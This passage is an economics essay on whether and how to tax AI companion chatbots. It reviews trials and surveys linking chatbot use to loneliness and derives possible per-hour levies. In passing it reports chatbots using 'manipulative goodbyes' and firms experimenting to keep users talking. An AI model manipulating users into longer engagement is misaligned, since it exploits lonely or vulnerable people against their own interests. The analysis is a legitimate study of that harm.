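The largest experiment produced the most worrying result. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The sample had 12,365 people, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). By the end, those asked to chat were lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives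 than the others. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant. This fits the idea of an internality, since someone who judges a chatbot by how the chats feel would overlook these harms.

People were randomly chosen to be asked to chat, so earlier loneliness can't explain the difference. But the trial provides little evidence about companion products. The team's *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) gives general assistants such as ChatGPT as examples of AI tools. Participants also kept their own count of the days they complied. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the control group could continue any personal chats they already had, so the trial compares more chatting with the usual amount, which for some people was not zero.

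It is also unclear whether the AI itself caused the harm. Before the trial, the researchers noted that talking about personal matters every day might make people dwell on their problems. Fréget later told Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination and leave people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. Writing a diary might have the same effect, but the trial had no diary group for comparison.

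A smaller trial did have one. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to do one of three things daily for two weeks: text an unfamiliar fellow student, chat with a chatbot designed to be a supportive friend, or write one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot was no better than the journal for loneliness, though it eased negative mood more.

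Li's result suggests what people could lose when they spend time with a chatbot instead of talking to a person, though it doesn't suggest that the chatbot hurt anyone. New students have many people to talk to, so isolated people may lose less. A New York pilot programme that gave a chatbot to nearly 1,000 older adults reported a decline in loneliness.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more. However, the researchers did not assign that perception, and the measure counted helpful and harmful effects together.

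This doesn't contradict the French result, because a trial of that size would probably miss a small effect. With two equal groups of n people, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations

The French trial by Fréget and colleagues planned to have 4,000 people in each group at the end, so the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 0.06 standard deviations. Guingrich and Graziano's trial had about 91 in each group, which raises that figure to 0.41. Adjusting for people's starting scores lowers both figures, but the smaller trial could still easily have missed an effect several times larger than the smallest one the French trial could detect. Because the French trial could detect such small effects, the harm it found may be small.

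One longer trial found benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of a group of 486 American students access to Flourish for six weeks. Flourish is the wellness app that never used a manipulative goodbye in De Freitas and colleagues' test. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but slightly faster among students with the app, who also reported more positive feelings and a stronger sense of belonging. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

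The students used Flourish for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, and it encourages people to do things with others, such as complimenting someone. The comparison group was waiting for access, so some of the benefit may have come from being given something to do. Two of the researchers work for the company, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares. The trial is still evidence that a chatbot can be built to steer people toward contact with others, and a tax on minutes would apply to time on such a chatbot at the same rate as time on any other.

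### Relief now, loneliness later

Studies disagree partly because researchers ask people how they feel at different times. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured loneliness immediately before and after a 15-minute activity. On a 100-point scale, it fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who talked to a chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to another participant. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group, after the researchers excluded about half their recruits for failing comprehension checks. The results held when they included those people.

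In a second trial, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, and it continued to relieve their loneliness. De Freitas et al. and Fréget et al. could both be right, since someone might feel better after every chat and still be lonelier at the end of the month because they had seen fewer people.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. The warmer versions put people in a better mood after a chat than the colder ones did, but this advantage faded over the month. By the end, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimate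 for emotional health was precise enough to rule out a difference of much more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

The topic mattered slightly more. People assigned to discuss emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people assigned to discuss politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people in a separate study who had chatted only once. The emotional group was doing about as well as those people, while the politics group was doing better. The researchers infer that people may have missed out on a benefit by spending the month on emotional chats, rather than being harmed directly. But they didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

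### Taking the chatbot away

Experiments that introduce people to chatbots may not show the effects of habitual use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a deactivation experiment, in which researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a product. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

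Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks. Its members also saw people in person more often and felt better supported. Some asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the group that stopped was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group. Stopping had no significant effect on mood or on broader measures of well-being.

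This supports the French finding from the opposite direction, but it is weak evidence about companions. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants had also all agreed to give up AI in return for $40 a week, which would have excluded anyone too attached to a companion to give it up for that amount. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, but Zhao and colleagues found a similar result after adjusting for the dropouts.

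The French trial and the deactivation experiment suggest that ordinary chatbot use makes people slightly lonelier on average. Neither tested a product like Character.AI, so a regulator that applied their results to companions would be guessing. It could underestimate the harm, because companions are more likely than work assistants to replace a friend, or overestimate it, because people who choose a companion may get more from it than people whom researchers ask to chat.

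### From an average to an extra hour

Even a precise average wouldn't give a regulator the number it needs. Suppose the loneliness that a companion causes follows a simple formula:

harm = a + b × h

Suppose the harm from using a companion for h hours a day is a + bh, where a is the harm from using one at all and b is the further harm from each daily hour. A levy on time should depend only on b. To take an invented example, suppose a trial finds that chatting for 15 minutes a day raises loneliness by 0.06 standard deviations. If all of this comes from a, someone who chats for two hours a day is also 0.06 lonelier, and the levy on time should be zero. If all of it comes from b, then b is 0.24 an hour and the two-hour user is 0.48 lonelier. The trial can't distinguish between these cases because it tested only one amount of use.

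Researchers have also tested only tiny amounts of use. The table shows how much use they asked of participants, except in the Flourish trial, where it shows actual use. Fang and colleagues' 2025 trial is discussed below.

| Trial | Amount of use | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes a day | 7 days | 1.75 hours |
| Cachia and colleagues | 5–20 minutes a week | 6 weeks | 0.5–2 hours |
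| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day | 28 days | 2.3 hours |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5–10 minutes each weekday | 4 weeks | 1.7–3.3 hours |
| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 10 minutes a day | 21 days | 3.5 hours |

If Character.AI's average user spends 120 minutes a day on it, they reach 3.5 hours in less than two days. These trials show roughly what happens to people who try a chatbot for a few weeks. None of them required enough use to be taxed under Carnovale and Ramirez's tax with a 60-minute threshold.

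Zhao and colleagues came closer, because their participants were already regular users. They tested whether people who had spent more time with AI each day benefited more from stopping, and the estimated relationship was almost exactly zero (p = 0.965). At first sight, this counts strongly against a tax on time.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations either way, so someone whose daily use was one standard deviation above average might have become anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations less lonely by stopping. Participants also estimated their own daily time, and errors in those estimates would tend to hide a real relationship. Most of that time went on work, which could easily affect people differently from time spent with an AI companion.

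How long someone had been a user did matter (p = 0.021). Stopping reduced loneliness by a further 0.11 for each standard deviation longer that people had held a ChatGPT account. On those figures, someone one standard deviation above the average would become about 0.21 less lonely, while someone one standard deviation below it would hardly change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. But people chose when to start, so early adopters may have been different to begin with. If the first explanation is right, harm depends on accumulated habit, and an hour of use harms a new user less than it would harm the same person a few years later.

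Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth, not the time people spent with it. People became most attached to a moderately warm version, and the warmest version put some of them off. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version that produced the most attachment.

Their results also suggest that repetition matters, at least for attachment. In their first chat, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth chat the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, people grew sadder about each conversation ending, especially in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Giving people a warm version instead of a cold one led to about one more case of this pattern for every 23 people. Emotional conversations with a warm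 version, compared with political ones with a cold version, led to one more case for every 11.

Wanting something more while enjoying it less is a warning sign of dependence, so later hours may do more harm than earlier ones. But these people chatted for at most about ten minutes a day, and the attachment brought no measurable loss of well-being within the month. A regulator would need to know whether it would do so after a year of chatting for two hours every evening.

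### Who the heavy users are

Studies of people who choose their own hours cover much heavier use, but they can't easily separate the effects of that use from its causes. For example, Fang and colleagues ran a trial in which they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and assigned each person to text or voice and to a kind of conversation. The assignments made no significant difference overall, but people who chose to chat for longer ended up worse off.

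The second finding is correlational, even though it came from a randomised trial, because the researchers randomised the type of chat and let participants choose how long to chat. Lonely people may have chatted longer because they had more to talk about or more free evenings. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps but doesn't solve the problem. If someone's relationship ended in the second week, they might chat more and feel lonelier because of the breakup, and the data would look the same as if the chatbot had caused the loneliness.

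A longer study indicates that chatbot use and loneliness probably influence each other. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The news site 404 Media reports that they surveyed participants once a quarter. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. The analyses were exploratory, and Folk and Dunn urge caution about them.

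If both effects are real, the raw link between use and loneliness overstates the harm. A levy based on that link would charge companies partly for loneliness that users already had.

The best data on a dedicated companion product come from Character.AI. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States, 237 of whom also donated chats containing 464,687 messages. People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. But those who named companionship as their main purpose reported well-being 0.48 standard deviations lower, and that gap was wider among intensive users.

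More intensive use went with feeling better for some people and worse for others, but the survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show what caused either pattern. Zhang and colleagues measured intensity by adapting a scale of how far Facebook had become part of people's lives, rather than by counting hours. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), intensive users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful had high well-being. The scale may partly measure how much people value the chatbot, which would help explain why high scorers were happier.

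People's stated reasons for using Character.AI also differed from what they did there:

| Evidence of companionship | Share |
|---|---|
| Users who named it as their main purpose | 11.8% |
| Users who described their chatbot in such terms, for example as a friend or partner | 51.0% |
| Chat donors with at least one companionship conversation | 92.9% |

A single conversation was enough to count toward the last figure, and some of the romance was role-play within a story. Still, 80.3% of the donated sessions involved someone seeking emotional or social support. A study that relied on the purpose people stated would classify most of these people as using the product for something else.

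The gap also affects how to interpret the lower well-being of the 11.8%. Many other users had similar conversations and described their chatbots in similar words. The people who named companionship may have differed partly in their circumstances, and they did tend to have smaller social networks. If so, their low well-being reflects those circumstances more than their use of the app.

Members of the same team later surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued use went with lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for well-being at the start. But one standard deviation more intensity at the start predicted well-being only 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through continued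 use.

Time spent with other people accounted for most of the connection between continued use and low well-being. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others felt worse. The French trial and the deactivation experiment found the same pattern, so part of the explanation is probably that chatbot use replaces time with people. However, the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use, so they can't tell whether someone stopped seeing friends because of a chatbot or lost their friends and then turned to one.

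Heavier users and people with higher well-being were also less likely to answer the second survey, so the remaining group had lighter use and lower well-being than the original one. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could observe, but they couldn't account for heavy users who dropped out because their year had gone very badly or very well.

### A trial that varies the hours

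To trace harm against hours, researchers would have to assign the hours. They could recruit adults who already spend about two hours a day with a companion and divide them at random into four groups. One would have no limit, and the others would have daily limits of 80 minutes, 40 minutes and zero. The app's own logs would record actual use. The pattern across the groups would then show where the harm lies:

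| If harm comes from | Loneliness would fall most between |
|---|---|
| Each hour equally | No group in particular, since every step down would help equally |
| Using a companion at all | 40 minutes and zero |
| Very long use | No limit and 80 minutes |

Only the first pattern would support the same charge for every minute of use. The second would support a charge per user, and the third a charge above a daily threshold.

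By the earlier formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between neighbouring groups takes about 1,570 people per group, or about 6,300 in total, which is half the size of the French sample. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take four times as many, about 25,000, though adjusting for starting scores would reduce that number. A company with millions of users could easily recruit that many, and Chai has already run experiments on live users to find out what keeps them talking. Stanford HAI reports that the Character.AI survey team is considering usage limits as a possible remedy, so a trial of this kind may come soon.

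The trial would need to last for months. In the first weeks, people cut off from a companion might feel worse because they missed it, and researchers would mistake this for evidence that using it had been good for them. Researchers would also have to track use of other chatbots, since someone who reached the limit on Replika could continue on ChatGPT, and let people in crisis exceed their limit. None of the trials described here recruited schoolchildren, whom most of the new laws are meant to protect. An ethics board would probably be reluctant to let researchers assign a child two hours a day with a companion, but a trial that only reduced children's existing use would be easier to defend.

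Researchers could also give each group both a warm and a cool version of the companion, as Kirk and colleagues did, to test whether an hour with one does more harm than an hour with the other. They could also replace the limits with prices. Each user would receive the same weekly allowance, pay a randomly chosen hourly charge from it, and keep the rest. Users would then give up the hours they valued least, as they would under a levy passed on as an hourly price. The trial would measure how much better off they were without those hours.

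## Whose costs count, and how they become a rate

A trial that measured how much lonelier each extra hour of chatting makes people wouldn't be enough to set a tax rate. A government would also have to put a monetary value on that loneliness and leave out whatever users had already taken into account when they decided to chat. It would then have to add the costs to friends, family and health services, which users have less reason to consider.

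### Costs to other people

The company other people lose when someone turns to AI is the external cost with the most evidence, but researchers have studied only the users' side of it. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the extra social contact among people who gave up AI grew over the fortnight, and they worked about as long as before. Asked how their social lives had changed, 18.8% described seeking more contact with others, and 7.7% mentioned turning to people instead of AI. The people they turned to may have welcomed this, but the researchers surveyed only the participants.

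The solitary dinners in the French trial raise the same question. *Les malheurs du dîneur solitaire* (Prati and Senik, 2026) reports that French people who share more lunches and dinners are more satisfied with their lives and less lonely. If shared meals cause some of that difference, someone who stays at home with a chatbot may deprive the person they would have eaten with of the benefit. But the finding is a correlation, and happier people may get more invitations.

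It is also debatable how much lost company a tax should count. A partner or a young child has a stronger claim on someone's time than a friend, who has no claim on any particular evening. Nobody proposes taxing novels because they keep readers at home. If a government taxed AI companions for every evening users would otherwise have spent with other people, it would have to explain why it didn't tax television for the same reason.

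Costs to a public health service or an insurer are easier to justify counting, because patients rarely pay the full cost of their own treatment. None of the chatbot trials described here provides an estimate. Suppose one companion user in 1,000 needs an extra $5,000 of publicly funded treatment each year. That averages $5 per user a year, or about 0.7 cents an hour for people who chat for two hours a day. Any treatment that companions made unnecessary would reduce the figure.

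Faivre and Cen think that violations of people's rights, such as loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for a tax. If a company leaks someone's intimate conversations, a payment to the treasury does nothing for that person.

### When a user's own loss counts

Suppose that another hour with a companion late at night is worth $4 to someone, and that being tired the next day costs them $3. They know this and stay up, for a net gain of $1. A $3 levy for the tiredness would charge them for a loss they already bear, so they would go to bed. They would lose the $1 gain, and nobody else would benefit. A loss that users foresee and accept therefore doesn't justify a Pigouvian levy, however large the loss is.

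Now suppose the hour is worth only $2, and at midnight the person counts tomorrow's $3 of tiredness as $1.50. They stay up and are $1 worse off. A levy of $1.50 on the hour would raise the cost they weigh to the full $3, so they would go to bed.

The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin (2006) analysed taxes on this kind of mistake in *Optimal Sin Taxes*. In their approach, the internality is:

internality = (1 − β) × later cost

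Here β is the weight people give to the later cost when they choose. It is 1 for someone with perfect self-control and 0.5 for the person in the second example. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that the best tax can be large even if most people have few self-control problems. If the government returns the revenue in equal shares, people with good self-control can gain too, because they use less of the taxed product than average and so get back more than they paid.

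With costs to others included, the basic rate is:

levy = external cost + average internality

The average should give most weight to the people whose use the levy would change.

Regret is weak evidence of an internality. The next morning, people are tired and the pleasure is over, so they may regret an evening they would choose again. Choices made for themselves in advance are better evidence, because people make them when they are neither tempted nor tired.

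### How economists measured the mistake for social media

The experiment in Brookings' *Digital addiction* relied on such advance choices. In 2020 the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, their use was still 12 minutes a day lower than the comparison group's.

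To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set optional daily limits on each app, which took effect the following day. 89% of them set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, though someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for a tool that only restricts them.

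From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that the 48 minutes a day due to self-control problems cost each person about $4.62 over three weeks, or 27.5 cents for each of the 16.8 unwanted hours. The loss per hour starts at zero at the amount of use people would have chosen in advance and rises from there, so the last hour costs about twice the average. A levy to correct this overuse would therefore be about 55 cents an hour, assuming the internality is the same for every hour and use falls steadily as the price rises.

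This doesn't mean that social media harms its users overall, since people can use something more than they would like and still be glad to have it. The participants were also volunteers who had help setting their limits, and the study took place during the pandemic, before short videos became so common.

### People who use a product because others do

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, measured a cost that users impose on one another. They asked more than 1,000 American college students what it would take to get them to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They told the students that some answers would lead to real offers, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

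| Who gives up the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, while others get the same request | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus, valued by users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone taking part on campus, valued by users and non-users | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The average user wanted to be paid to quit alone but would have paid to have everyone quit together. Among users who wished the app didn't exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. The researchers found no such trap for a maps app, whose users don't care who else uses it.

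Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that some tax on social media could make these students better off on average. They don't propose a rate, because a tax that drove some users away would help non-users but make the app less valuable to everyone who stayed.

### Does either mechanism apply to a private conversation?

People who don't use Replika aren't left out of social events, so fear of missing out is probably a minor reason for using a companion. Social pressure does affect demand for other kinds of AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), parents of teenagers were willing to pay over 60% more for an AI subscription when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. But those parents were worried about their children falling behind at school, and a companion doesn't give anyone an advantage over their classmates.

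Other people's opinions may even reduce demand for romantic companions. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, asked 1,989 Americans about five uses of chatbots, and romance attracted the least interest. Respondents reported less interest than they expected other people to have, a gap the researchers attribute to stigma. After correcting for it, they estimate that a free romantic companion would benefit users on balance, the reverse of the social media result. The correction is valid only if respondents hid their own interest rather than overestimating other people's. If it is right, and the stigma fades as companions become common, each new user slightly reduces the stigma for later users.

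A trap could still form if enough of someone's friends spend their evenings with AI companions, because fewer people would be free to meet and a companion might become the best option left. To test this, researchers would have to study groups of friends, as Bursztyn and colleagues studied campuses.

Self-control problems are more likely to carry over, because they can arise whenever one person faces a temptation. There is some evidence of habit. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment ended, people who had given up AI for the full fortnight reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the others, but ChatGPT records, which about half the original participants shared, showed no significant difference.

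People can form habits by learning what a product is good for, so a habit isn't necessarily a mistake. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cautions that heavy chatbot use may remain purposeful and controlled. The manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested are better evidence of an internality, though a small one.

Repeating the social media experiment with companion users would be more informative. Researchers could offer them a daily limit, record how many set one, and ask what they would pay to keep it. Without such a study, an estimate of the internality has to rely on data from another product or on surveys of well-being.

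### From life satisfaction to dollars an hour

Some governments already put a money value on well-being. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance values a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, at £13,000 if it lasts a year. Its range is £10,000 to £16,000, all in 2019 prices. In principle, a regulator could use such a value to convert the fall in life satisfaction that Fréget and colleagues found into a rate:

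user's loss per hour = fall in points × value of one point for a year ÷ 365 ÷ hours added per day

The calculation takes four assumptions:

1. **The fall in life satisfaction** is 0.06 standard deviations, the smallest effect the trial was designed to detect reliably. If one standard deviation is 2 points, the fall is 0.12 points.
2. **The value of a point** is $20,000 a year, roughly the British figure after inflation and conversion into dollars. The fall then costs $2,400 a year, or $6.58 a day, for as long as the daily chats continue.
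3. **The time added** is 15 minutes a day, which makes the loss $26.30 an hour. Fréget, Reshef and Senik's plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), provides for recording the days and frequency of use but not the minutes. The right figure is the average difference between the two groups, including people who skipped days and people in the control group who chatted anyway.
4. **The share of the loss that users fail to weigh** is half, which gives an internality of $13.15 an hour.

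The trial can't supply the last number, because the researchers asked participants to chat. People who choose a companion for themselves may have a better idea of what it costs them. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Internality per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $13.15 |
| Life satisfaction falls by 0.02 standard deviations instead of 0.06 | $4.38 |
| A point is worth $10,000 a year instead of $20,000 | $6.58 |
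| People chat for an extra 5 minutes a day instead of 15 | $39.45 |
| People chat for an extra 60 minutes a day instead of 15 | $3.29 |
| Users fail to weigh 10% of the loss instead of half | $2.63 |
| All the harm comes from using a chatbot at all, however briefly | $0.00 |

The internality is 11 cents an hour with the smaller effect, the lower value of a point, 60 extra minutes and the 10% share. Reasonable people could defend either that figure or $13.15, which is 120 times as large.

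Most of these rates would end the business as it now exists. If Character.AI's users average two hours a day, the company earns about 0.7 cents per hour of use, so even a levy of 11 cents an hour would be about 15 times its revenue. At $13.15 an hour, almost nobody would keep chatting if they had to pay the levy themselves.

The method itself may inflate the figure. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to use social media less, an index of their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. If that had been a rise in life satisfaction, the same formula would put the loss from social media at $10.57 an hour, about 19 times the 55 cents derived from people's own choices. But the improvement came mainly from better concentration, and life satisfaction didn't change significantly. The well-being formula also counts every loss, including those people foresaw, while the 55 cents counts only overuse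 that people would have prevented in advance. And an eighth of a point in a survey answer may not be worth an eighth of the Treasury's value for a whole point.

The method based on people's choices is the better starting point for a levy on internalities, because it comes closer to measuring a mistake. But the only available figure is for social media. If companions had the same internality, the levy would still be far more per hour than Character.AI earns, but users who valued the conversation could plausibly pay it.

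### What people gain

Only benefits that users overlook, or that go to other people, should reduce the rate of the levy. Users already consider the pleasure of a conversation, and any loss they foresee, when they decide to have it. Life satisfaction scores also reflect both good and bad effects, so subtracting the benefits from the French result would count them twice.

Total benefits matter more when a levy is high enough to make people give up a product entirely. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. They estimate that users would want $124.50 on average, with a median of about $11.40. The average is much higher because some people value chatbots highly, and 12% refused even $500.

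These offers were hypothetical and covered all uses of AI, including work, so the value of a companion alone could be much lower. They still help check the worked rate, which implies that daily personal chats cost each user $200 a month in lost life satisfaction. If so, 15 minutes of conversation a day does more damage than the average user thinks all their AI tools are worth. Users may be badly mistaken, but an error in one of the rate's assumptions is at least as likely.

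### Who would pay

A levy passed on to users would fall partly on people who are already unhappy. According to CRÉDOC (2026), a French research centre, 23% of people under 40 in France use AI as a friend, a lover or a source of psychological support. This use is more common among people who are distressed or feel lonely.

The levy could also take a larger share of poorer people's income. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income was only weakly related to how much people valued chatbots. If use of companions follows the same pattern, rich and poor users would pay similar amounts. A levy of $10 a month is 0.5% of a $2,000 monthly income but only 0.1% of a $10,000 one.

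Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) adjust the rate for these effects in *Regressive Sin Taxes*. In simplified form, their formula is:

levy = e + γ × (1 + σ) − R

Here e is the external cost and γ is the average internality. The term σ is positive if the tax corrects more of poorer people's mistakes than of richer people's, since a dollar saved matters more to someone with less money. R is the penalty for taking money from poorer people. It is larger if they use the product more, or if users hardly respond to the price, because the tax then takes their money without correcting much.

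Suppose that e is 5 cents an hour, γ is 40 cents, σ is 0.2 and R is 10 cents. The levy is then 5 + 48 − 10 = 43 cents, slightly less than the unadjusted 45 cents. If lonely users kept chatting regardless of the price, R could be large enough to cancel most of the levy.

Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky applied their full formula to sugary drinks. They estimated that Americans would drink about a third less of them if they knew as much about nutrition as dietitians and had the self-control they wanted. The resulting tax was between 1 and 2.1 cents an ounce. Nobody could do the same for companions yet, because there are no expert users whose choices could serve as the standard.

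The government could also return the revenue through equal payments to everyone. Light users and non-users would be better off, but a lonely person who chatted every evening would still lose money overall. Spending the revenue on clubs, counselling or other kinds of company would help that person more directly, if they wanted to use these services.

### The objection from paternalism

Critics of taxes on internalities object that adults are entitled to make their own mistakes, and that officials know less about a person's life than that person does. The objection is especially strong for AI companions because, if Ash and colleagues are right about the stigma, the officials who set the rate may share it and could mistake their distaste for evidence of harm.

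Supporters can reply that the levy needn't rely on officials' idea of a good life, because it can count only the use that people themselves wanted to avoid. Anyone who still wants an hour with a companion can pay for it. Companies also work hard to influence how much time people spend with their products, so users aren't left entirely to their own judgement even without a levy.

This reply works well for a rate based on limits people set for themselves, but less well for one based on life satisfaction, because someone may knowingly accept a lower score for the sake of a relationship they care about. If people are willing to set limits, a government could simply require companies to offer them. Allcott and colleagues favour such tools for adults and suggest that governments could make limits the default and let users change them or turn them off.

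Limits also fall short, because they help only people who recognise the problem. Participants in the social media experiment consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps. A levy would also reach people who never thought they needed a limit, including those who didn't need one.

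## What one rate can correct when users are harmed unequally

A levy of so many cents an hour undercharges people whom a companion harms badly and overcharges people whom it doesn't harm at all. To avoid both errors, a government would need a separate rate for each user, and it would have to know how much harm each one suffers. The economist Peter Diamond worked out the best compromise. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, considered congested facilities whose users cause different amounts of harm but all pay the same price. The best surcharge is a weighted average of those harms:

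best uniform rate = Σ(mᵢ × bᵢ) ÷ Σbᵢ

Here mᵢ is the marginal harm of user i, and bᵢ is the number of hours that user gives up for each dollar added to the hourly price. Someone who would chat just as long at any price has a bᵢ of zero and doesn't affect the rate, however much harm they suffer, because the levy can't change what they do. Diamond modeled harms to other people, but the same weights apply to internalities.

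### When one user in five is vulnerable

Suppose a companion has five users. Each hour does one of them $1 of harm that they fail to weigh, and does the other four none. As in the earlier worked example, each user gives up one hour a day for every dollar added to the hourly price. Assume that users pay the whole levy and that the government returns the money to them. The best rate then follows in four steps:

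1. A levy of t dollars makes each user give up t hours. Only the vulnerable user's hours do harm, so harm falls by t dollars.
2. The hours given up were worth between zero and t dollars more than their price, or t ÷ 2 on average. Each user therefore loses t² ÷ 2, and all five lose 2.5t².
3. The net gain is t − 2.5t². It is largest at t = $0.20, where it is $0.20 − $0.10 = $0.10 a day.
4. A perfectly targeted levy would charge the vulnerable user $1 an hour and the others nothing. It would prevent $1 of harm at a cost of $0.50, a net gain of $0.50.

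The best uniform levy therefore recovers 20% of the possible gain. A higher rate would protect the vulnerable user better, but the extra loss to the other four would exceed the extra benefit. Above $0.40 an hour, the levy would be worse than no levy, and at $1 it would cost these five people a net $1.50 a day.

If the vulnerable user responds half as strongly, giving up half an hour for each dollar, the net gain becomes 0.5t − 2.25t², which is largest at about $0.11. The table also includes a case in which the vulnerable user responds twice as strongly as the others.

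| Vulnerable user's response | Best uniform rate | Gain from that rate | Gain from perfect targeting | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | $0.11 | $0.03 | $0.25 | 11% |
| The same | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 20% |
| Twice as strong | $0.33 | $0.33 | $1.00 | 33% |

Average harm is 20 cents an hour in every row, so a government that knew only this average would charge 20 cents an hour throughout. In the first row, that rate would recover 4% of the possible gain.

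How much a uniform rate can recover also depends on how unevenly the harm is spread. If everyone responds alike:

share recovered = 1 ÷ (1 + (standard deviation of harm ÷ average harm)²)

If one user in ten suffered $2 of harm an hour, instead of one in five suffering $1, the best rate would still be 20 cents but would recover only 10%. If each hour in the original example also cost other people 50 cents, regardless of who was chatting, the best rate would rise to 70 cents and recover about 75%. A uniform levy therefore works much better for a cost that every hour imposes than for one concentrated on a few vulnerable people.

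### Who responds to a higher price

Nobody seems to have measured whether the companion users at greatest risk respond more or less than others to an hourly price. Evidence from other products is mixed.

A uniform tax is more useful for cars because the most polluting ones respond most to petrol prices. Knittel and Sandler (2013), in *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, matched Californian emissions tests to odometer readings. When petrol prices rose by 10%, the quarter of vehicles that emitted the most nitrogen oxides were driven 2.9% fewer miles, while the cleanest quarter were driven no less. The best petrol tax for local air pollution was therefore about 50% higher than one based on average emissions.

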